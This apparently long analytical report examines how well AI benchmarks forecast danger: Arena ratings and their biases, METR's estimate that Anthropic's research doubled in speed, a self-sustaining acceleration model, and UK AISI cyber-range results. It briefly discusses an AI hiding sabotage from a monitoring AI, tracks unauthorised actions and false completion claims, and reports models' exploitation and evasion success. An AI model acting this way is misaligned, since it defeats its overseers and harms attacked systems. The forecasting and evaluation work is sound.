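LMSYS first updated the ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. Recent results then count most, which suits human players because they improve and decline. A finished model does neither. In December 2023 LMSYS switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes together, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported much more stable ratings. The method gives each model a strength β and chooses the values for which

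log(odds that A beats B) = β_A − β_B

best matches the votes. Multiplying each β by about 174 and adding a constant turns it into a score that looks like a chess rating.

According to Arena, the average score of the top five models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 less than three years later. Some of that rise probably came from the growing number of strong models, because there were so few models in 2023 that the top five included some much weaker than GPT-4. The top score has risen more slowly recently, by 76 points in about 13 months. It was 1,451 in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* in autumn 2025 and 1,527 in November 2026, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon held first place.

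### GPT-4 to GPT-5 in votes

On October 16, 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) gave the original GPT-4 a score of 1,299 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 1,449. Under the rating formula, voters should prefer GPT-5's answer 70% of the time. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score on Epoch's mock maths competition rose from 1% to 87%, and the time horizon rose 34-fold.

| Case | Points a year | Time to gain 100 points | Time to gain 400 points |
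|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1967–1997 | 45 | 27 months | 107 months |
| Hex, if compute grew 4.5-fold a year | 330 | 4 months | 15 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 on Arena | 62 | 19 months | 77 months |
| Arena's top score, autumn 2025 to November 2026 | 70 | 17 months | 68 months |

Arena's vote-based scores have risen at a fairly even pace, but they don't reflect much of what changed in the models. In the same October table, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, scored 1,448. That was one point below GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than four months later.

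Anthropic's models are a starker example. In November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had 1,503 points on Arena, and the new Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502. The rate of improvement between those two scores is about zero, so a lead time estimated from them would imply that no danger point would ever arrive. Meanwhile, METR found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

The order of the leading models also depends on the scale. Fable 5.2 was eighth on Arena, 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, so voters would be expected to choose Gemini's answer over Fable's about 54% of the time. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Fable 5.2 first on a collection of tests and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Gemini 4 Carbon behind both.

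### What voters reward

Arena presents its text leaderboard as showing which model is best at "everyday chat". Most everyday questions don't require a model's full ability. If both answers are correct, voters choose by tone, layout or length. The same can happen if both are wrong and the voter can't tell. Either way, the weaker model wins more often than it would on a task only the stronger one could do, so the gap between their ratings shrinks.

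Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured how much presentation matters. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry fit for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, they used

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so that a 20-token difference matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. With these terms, the model strengths should depend less on style.

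Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The correction isn't perfect, because length and quality can be correlated. An answer that shows its reasoning may be both longer and more likely to be right. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

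The mix of votes also changes. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that it converts into contests partway through. These contests involve longer and harder prompts and more coding, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. It corrected for both biases, but the score no longer measures quite the same thing as it did in 2023, which complicates any rate of progress calculated across the change.

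### Testing many versions in private

Companies can also choose which versions to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, documented that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and keeps the best score can get a higher score through luck alone. If 27 equally good versions each had a measured score with a standard error of 5 points, the best score would be about 10 points too high on average. At 5 or 6 points a month, that error would look like nearly two months of progress.

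Arena replied that every developer could submit versions for testing, and that the ranking wasn't unfair just because one company chose to run more tests than others. It also said it published scores only for released models. Fresh votes after release would remove a gain that came from luck, but not one that came from tuning a model to please voters, because voters would still prefer the tuned model.

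Llama 4 had already exposed a weakness in this arrangement, because the version Meta promoted with its Arena score was not the one people could download. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Willison that the released model had not been tuned like the promoted one and therefore ranked lower. In the October 2025 table, the released Llama 4 Maverick was only 37 points above the original GPT-4.

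Arena has since added measures that come closer to a warning point. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, tracks how models behave during longer tasks, and an Alignment Index added in October covers unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a job. These measures don't rest on preference votes alone, but Arena is still revising how it calculates them. Until September 30, its "steerability" score rewarded a model for fixing a mistake after a user corrected it, but not for avoiding the mistake. Arena has promised to recalculate scores for earlier dates, which is necessary to measure a trend across the change.

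### Contests with the world

Lewis's main objection to Elo as a measure of AI capability would remain even with better voters and stricter rules. Being good at chess is nearly the same as beating opponents, but most work has to meet demands that don't depend on how well a rival would do. A bridge, for example, has to carry its load however badly another engineer would have designed it. Lewis argues that if one model beats another on a thousand coding tests for every one it loses, it isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

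A danger point usually describes something a model can do, such as carrying out a long project without help. A model's odds of beating another model don't show whether either can do this. Two models 400 Elo points apart might both fail at such a project, or both succeed.

The size of a rating gap also depends on the rules of the contest. Lewis notes that the better player wins more reliably in tennis than the better team does in football. A player who wins 60% of single games has a lead of 70 points. With no change in skill, the same player wins 68% of best-of-five matches, which nearly doubles the lead to 133 points.

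Chess ratings also become less informative near the top. The best programs rarely make a losing mistake and mostly draw from the normal starting position, so organisers start their games from unbalanced positions to find out which is stronger. Lewis questions whether those results still measure skill at ordinary chess.

### When relative strength is what matters

Some dangers are contests, though. Whether an intruder gets into a computer network depends on the intruder's skill and on the defences. The same is true of an AI system that tries to hide sabotage from another AI that monitors it. Here the gap between the two sides is the quantity of interest, and the time until they are level is

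lead time = (defender's rating − attacker's rating) / (attacker's yearly gain − defender's yearly gain).

In an invented example, defenders are rated 200 Elo points above attackers, so an attack succeeds 24% of the time. If attackers gain 150 points a year and defenders gain 100, the two sides will be level in four years. A forecaster who watched only the attackers would expect them to catch up in 16 months. If both sides gained points at the same rate, the gap would never close, however fast AI advanced. When a new model is available to everyone at once, the time before attackers catch up therefore depends heavily on how quickly defenders put it to use.

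Parity may be the wrong danger point, because attackers can often try again. If the odds are 10 to 1 against each attempt, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. Each side may also need more than one rating. Jones points out that Elo assumes transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, which makes the ratings useless there. Similarly, a defence that stops the strongest general attacker might fail against a weaker specialist.

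The danger point for AI as a whole is also partly relative, since it is the level at which people could no longer stop a catastrophe. Better defences would raise that level, but a score for the AI alone would not reflect the change. A rating of AI systems against the people and tools meant to contain them would reflect it, but would require the results of many contests. These would have to be exercises in which the AI can't do real harm but tries as hard as it would if the stakes were real.

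## AI research at Anthropic: general scores compared with measured research speed

Automated AI research may not cause a catastrophe by itself, but forecasters treat it as a danger point because it would speed up AI progress and so shorten every interval that follows. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, another step the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about 20 months at the recent rate. It would take ten months at twice that rate and two months at ten times that rate. If the rate instead doubled gradually over each year, the next step would take about 13 months and the one after it about seven. In some of the economic models that *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes, many years of progress would happen within months.

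Outside evaluators published their own estimate on November 5, 2026, five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold of two years of progress in one year.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

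METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the same scores gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

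The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute highly significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

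Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

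METR took no payment for the work, though it used Anthropic's models for free. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

### What the public scales showed

METR's public estimate is based on a version of the index, so it can't independently test that index. It can still show whether someone with only public scores would have noticed the acceleration. In the table, a value of 1 means the pace didn't change. The last two rows are rough calculations from figures given earlier.

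| Scale | Models | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Anthropic's, including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's index | All developers' | 1.4 |
| Epoch's index | From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | about 1 |
| METR's time horizons | Public models | 0.8 to 1.2 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-5 a little over a year later, close to the earlier trend of 14 points a year. Kinniment and colleagues report a time-horizon doubling time of 3.6 months, which falls between version 1.1's figures of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. The tasks changed between the two measurements, so this comparison is rough. Still, neither public scale shows the pace of progress coming close to doubling.

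Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in progress at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in pace otherwise. He argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Many forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

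The choice of models therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of scale. A company can use a model in its own research before releasing it, so the model can help accelerate that research before appearing on any public chart.

Although Anthropic had the internal scores, it described the speed-up cautiously, telling the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same risk report, in which the company's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

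METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's announcement came almost four months late, enough time for nearly eight months' worth of progress at twice the old pace. A measure with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether the true value is 1.97 or 2.03, so a company that waits for the measure to pass exactly 2 can act months late.

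### Twice the progress, ten times the researcher speed

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), who had no part in METR's assessment, derives this in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

The first step separates software from compute. If training compute keeps its old growth rate, software has to supply the whole increase. If software accounted for a share w of past growth, measured in logarithms, its own growth rate must rise by a factor of

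1 + 1/w.

Anthropic's older estimates give yearly factors of 4.2 for compute and 8.4 for everything else, which make w about 0.6 and the factor 2.7. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

In the second step, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally. Software progress then grows with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. In the last step, she accounts for faster research using up the easier ideas sooner. The help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, and she estimates that the necessary speed-up reaches about tenfold after several months. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth more than a team ten times as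 large.

Her second step is the least robust because its result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Labour would need to rise only 3- to 5-fold with the two-thirds weight that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI, but 8- to 27-fold with a weight of one third.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure but only weak support for it. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had said that even a fourfold speed-up in everything employees do was very unlikely.

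The table collects the numbers that someone might quote as "the" speed-up at Anthropic in 2026.

| Quantity | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer, second quarter | 8 |
| Researchers' speed, by staff's informal reports | about 12 |
| Researchers' speed, inferred by Cotra | about 10 |
| Growth of Anthropic's index | 1.9 |
| Overall progress on well-specified tasks, by METR's judgement | about 2 |

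Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. The other figures could all be right, but only the last two should be used as the divisor when calculating a lead time. A forecaster who used the tenfold figure would cut the time for another step like GPT-4 to GPT-5 from 20 months to two, whereas METR's estimate would cut it to about ten.

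### One task, two models

An experiment can measure research speed without relying on staff's impressions. METR's earlier trials compared developers working with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers declined to join a trial that began in August 2025 because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made AI look less useful than it was. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who took part, and people who ran several AI agents at once were hard to time.

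METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving every participant AI. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

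The two models came out about four months apart. At recent rates, the time horizon doubles roughly once in that period, and the Epoch index rises about five points. The doubling happens to be close to 1.8, but neither scale predicts how much human time a better model saves. A model that can handle tasks twice as long may save people very little time if they spend most of their hours deciding what to try, or nearly all of it if the model can now finish the whole job alone.

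The result also doesn't show how much AI speeds up research as a whole. It compares two models, so it leaves out any speed-up Opus 4.6 already gave. The task has a clear numerical goal, which suits AI. If a researcher spent a third of the week on such work, speeding up that third by a factor of 1.8 would speed up the whole week by a factor of only 1.17. A pilot on one task is too little to show a trend, but METR could repeat the design with each new model. Success is measured by running time, so the test would remain informative as long as the script could still get faster.

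### Judging models that outgrow the tests

Employers can also ask whether a model does the job well enough to replace an employee. In the trial that Hong described, Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and even the two that scored highest on its index did not meet its standard for an employee. Outscoring other models doesn't show how close a model is to an employer's minimum. Time horizons might have suggested more success, since METR's update had just put recent models at tasks of about a working week. The four-ability version of the index also placed the best models about level with a skilled generalist on agentic work. The trial is narrow because it applies one organisation's standard, but it tests models on work that the organisation needs done.

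Before Anthropic released its strongest models, METR faced the similar question of whether they could take over AI research. By then, its time-horizon tasks were of limited help. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that they gave an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview. In June, when its hardest software tasks had failed to set an upper limit for Mythos 5, METR gave a cautious verdict on that model and said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

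In September METR relied more on Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic, along with background information on trends. It had ten business days of access to the model to run a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, was a constrained version of a public AI research contest.

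Mythos 5.2 did well on the speedrun task. METR (2026) considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of that result and further information from Anthropic. METR thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but was uncertain. These observations date from September 23, before METR had finished its longer study inside the company, to which it refers readers for a fuller view. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries for both models, and METR approved the final wording.

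Both of METR's conclusions can be true, because a model that can't take over research may still help people enough to double a company's rate of progress. METR had raised this in its May review, objecting that Anthropic's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. Defining the danger point as "AI can do all of the research" would therefore place it after some of the acceleration it was meant to anticipate.

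### When acceleration sustains itself

Anthropic was also adding chips and staff during the acceleration, so it doesn't show that AI could keep speeding itself up without more of either. Tadepalli studies that harder case, a *software-driven intelligence explosion*, in which progress keeps accelerating even though the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed.

His model separates two kinds of improvement. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much a unit of compute (the chips that run finished models) produces on the tasks AI can already do. A model that writes better code for the same cost counts as more efficient here, although in everyday language we would call it more capable.

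As in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, technology A improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ,

where β (ideas getting harder to find) and λ (the effect of additional research) are as before, but R is now research output from people and AI together. As A rises, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Tadepalli's two conditions are

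efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1.

Here σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. The first condition requires that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles AI output per unit of compute. The second also requires that each doubling more than doubles the amount of research that would be possible if AI labour were unlimited and human tasks were the only constraint.

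Neither improvement can make up for the lack of the other. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and becomes so efficient that it needs no compute for them. People then concentrate on the other half, and with Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, total research can reach about six times what people could do alone. More efficiency can't raise that limit until AI learns further tasks. If AI instead learns more tasks but needs as much compute as before for each, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, so it gains no additional AI labour.

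To estimate the two ratios, Tadepalli uses growth rates that researchers can observe:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth / research labour growth

capability returns = (k × s × time-horizon growth) / ((1 − σ) × research labour growth).

The second formula assumes AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon. In the formula, k measures how quickly long tasks become rare, and s is the part of horizon growth that comes from software. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from the human completion times of 96 METR tasks. At that value, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

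| Input | Central value |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, in logarithms per year | 0.92 |
| Research labour growth, in logarithms per year | 0.86 |
| Time-horizon growth, in logarithms per year | 1.93 |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 |
| Task-length index, k | 1.31 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 |

These values give capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both central estimates are above one, though the efficiency estimate only barely, and both intervals include values below one, where the conditions fail. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of draws. The capability condition alone held in another 37%, and the efficiency condition alone in 7%. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy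 and come from past AI development.

The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, whereas knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Knowing time-horizon growth exactly would remove almost none. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

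Time horizons have recently been growing faster. If their doubling time falls from version 1.1's 4.3 months to 3.6 and the other inputs stay the same, the capability returns rise from 3.45 to about 4.1. But whether the acceleration lasts depends on the smaller of the two returns, the efficiency returns, which remain at 1.07. That figure uses a pooled efficiency rate of 0.92, which combines estimates from 0.09 to 1.17. On their own, those estimates would give efficiency returns between 0.1 and 1.4.

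The model leaves out two other possible bottlenecks, compute for training new models and compute for experiments. It also uses METR's tasks, which are mostly tidy, to represent AI research. If AI lags on work that needs judgement, as METR's newer tests suggest, it can do a smaller share of research than its time horizon implies. The capability condition depends on whether that share keeps growing fast enough.

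### Why one scale can't show both conditions

Suppose two models both have a 40-hour horizon and the same score on the Epoch index, but one costs a tenth as much to run. A company with a fixed number of chips gets ten times as much AI labour from the cheaper model. Neither metric reflects this, because both measure which tasks a model completes, regardless of cost. The price of reaching a fixed score does reflect it, but that price can fall tenfold without AI becoming able to do any new research tasks, which leaves people as the bottleneck.

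Effective compute combines two kinds of improvement in one number, so an increase could mean that AI can do a wider range of tasks or that it needs less compute for tasks it could already do. Tadepalli's conditions also compare each improvement with the growth of research labour, which no test of a model can measure. Watching for a self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires at least three series of figures: the share of research tasks AI can do, the compute it needs for a fixed set of them, and the growth of the research labour behind both.

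Some of these data exist inside Anthropic. Tadepalli notes that the company has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. It publishes only the overall shares, not the categories or their ratings. Anthropic also redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw, which might narrow the uncertainty about efficiency.

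## Cyberattack and biological tests: whether general scales predict dangerous skills

Forecasters worry about automated AI research mainly because it would speed up everything else. Other skills could cause harm directly, and testers have measured a few of them often enough to compare the results with general scales.

A scale *tracks danger* if a model's position on it predicts whether the model will pass a dangerous-capability test, before anyone runs that test. The prediction has to use earlier models only, because a curve fitted afterwards can match almost any results. A forecaster can write it as

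P(model passes the test) = F(model's position on the general scale),

estimate F from past models and check it on the next one. The same scale may do this well for one danger and badly for another.

Skill at attacking computer systems is the easiest case to check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked it since 2023 and has built harder tests as models improved.

### Cyber results from 2024 to 2026

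AISI's simplest tests are isolated tasks in which a model must find and use a weakness in a small test system. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks, and they completed half by the time AISI published its first report on trends. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

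Real attacks require many steps in a row, so AISI also built *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to work its way through. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

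AISI estimates time horizons much as METR does, but only on cyber tasks and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, separately estimated 50% horizons by testing ten security professionals. According to The Decoder, it found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

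AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The table shows how long it would take to reach eight hours, which is 4.9 doublings away.

| Estimate | Doubling time | From 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 48 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 39 months |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 28 months |
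| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 23 months |

By May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been behind the best models at the time. Still, even the fastest of these estimates looks much too slow.

The February trend had seemed solid before this failure. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. That check shows that the trend didn't depend on any single past model, but it can't show that the next model will follow the trend.

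### Larger budgets and later versions

A model's result also depends on how much text it may process while working. AISI limits each isolated task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without this limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. On the ranges, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

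Recent models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so a small fixed budget understates the gap between them. Costa notes that fixed-budget scores can even rank systems in the wrong order. An attacker who uses a larger budget may therefore have a more dangerous tool than the standard test suggests, even though the model's training compute is the same.

Versions of a model that share a name can also differ in capability. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed that range. A forecast based on a general score has to use the score of the version that people will run.

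### What the general scales showed in advance

Until April 2026, general scales were a good guide to the pace of progress in cyber skills. AISI calculated from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Mythos Preview broke this pattern because it was far above the trend on AISI's cyber tasks, but including it shortened the doubling time on METR's tasks only to 4.0 months.

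Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a version of Epoch's index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A forecast that extended the cyber trend would have put Mythos Preview's level in November 2026 instead of April.

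Whether a general index gave any sign of this is less clear, because Mythos Preview looked on trend on Epoch's index but not on Anthropic's. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that the two charts use the same Anthropic scores. One compares the model only with Anthropic's earlier models, while the other converts the scores to compare it with OpenAI's and Google's. In any case, Anthropic could calculate the score only once it had a model to test, so the index gave no warning months ahead.

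A general index may also miss a jump in cyber skills because hardly any of its tests involve them. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch had to add 34 cyber benchmarks to build its current cyber index. Because Epoch scales that index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, it can show a sudden jump in cyber skills, but not whether they have grown faster than general ability over several years.

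The general index mostly ranks models released close together in the right order. The table compares Epoch AI's scores with AISI's results on expert-level tasks, as reported by The Decoder.

| Model | General index | Expert-level cyber tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 71.4% |

The models are in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them on the general index are a poor guide to the gaps in tasks completed. GPT-5.5 is 2.2 index points above GPT-5.4, which is less than two months of ordinary progress and well within the error of the scores, yet it completed 19 percentage points more of the tasks. On The Last Ones, the order differed too, as Opus 4.6 got further through the range than GPT-5.4 despite scoring 1.5 points lower on the general index.

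The index did better with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model whose general score roughly predicted its cyber skills. That score, 152, lies between those of Claude Opus 4.5 (150) and Opus 4.6 (155). AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on isolated cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 on the ranges, which put it about four to seven months behind the frontier.

The worst prediction failure is on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public can do with them. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161 on the general index and GPT-6 Astra scores 166, a gap of about four months at the usual rate. That gap would not have led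 a forecaster to expect the success rate to rise from zero to 100% of completed runs.

Direct experience with cyber tests wasn't enough to predict how long the range would last, either. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to build, and AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer. Once both models succeed every time, they differ on the test only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

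The same five-point rise came with very uneven gains in individual skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports an increase from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection, so a danger that depended on evasion would have come hardly any closer. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

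OpenAI relied on direct tests to assess Astra's cyber capability. SiliconANGLE reported that in August 2026 the company announced it couldn't rule out that this capability was "Critical", the higher of the two risk ratings in its safety framework. According to the report, OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before, from cyber tests and expert assessments. Outsiders can't check whether training compute would have predicted the result, because few compute figures are available for recent closed models.

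### Why a high correlation doesn't give a date

The best-known comparison of general ability with hazardous knowledge is *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues. In it, models with higher general scores tended to do better on a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. Those models are now several generations old, and answering such questions is much easier than carrying out an attack.

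METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, lists scores that allow a small comparison for biology. The two biological tests in the table cover laboratory protocols, which matter for both ordinary research and weapons.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.7% | 91.8% | – |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 39.0% | 42.6% | – |
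| BioLP-Bench | 20% | 33% | 38.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 57.4% | 73.1% (o1-preview) | 79% |

All four scores rose together, so they would be positively correlated. But o1 closed about 70% of GPT-4o's gap to the experts on BioLP-Bench while gaining less than four points on SimpleQA, which would have looked like a minor update to someone watching SimpleQA. On the Epoch index, o1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o, equal to a year of progress at the present rate.

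Even a very high correlation leaves a lot of uncertainty about dates. Suppose a model's dangerous skill, expressed in index points, equals its general score plus a random error. If the general scores have a standard deviation s and the correlation between score and skill is r, the error has a standard deviation of

s × √(1/r² − 1).

The next table uses invented values. General scores have a standard deviation of 12 points across all models, old and new, but only 2 points among the leading ones. Scores at the frontier rise by 14 points a year.

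| Correlation across all models | 90% range for the date of crossing a threshold | Correlation among leading models only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.4 months either way | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 5.6 months either way | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 8.2 months either way | 0.33 |

Even a correlation of 0.95 leaves a window of 11 months here. Most of the correlation comes from models from 2026 being better at everything than models from 2023, so it is little help in predicting which of this year's models will be the first to reach a given threshold.

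The table also assumes that the forecaster knows where the threshold lies on the general scale, which nobody can observe before a model has passed a test. The threshold is harder to guess for long attacks, because small gains in reliability compound over many steps, as they may on METR's longer tasks. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% would raise a model's chance of completing 32 steps in a row from 3% to 52%.

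### Benchmarks as tripwires

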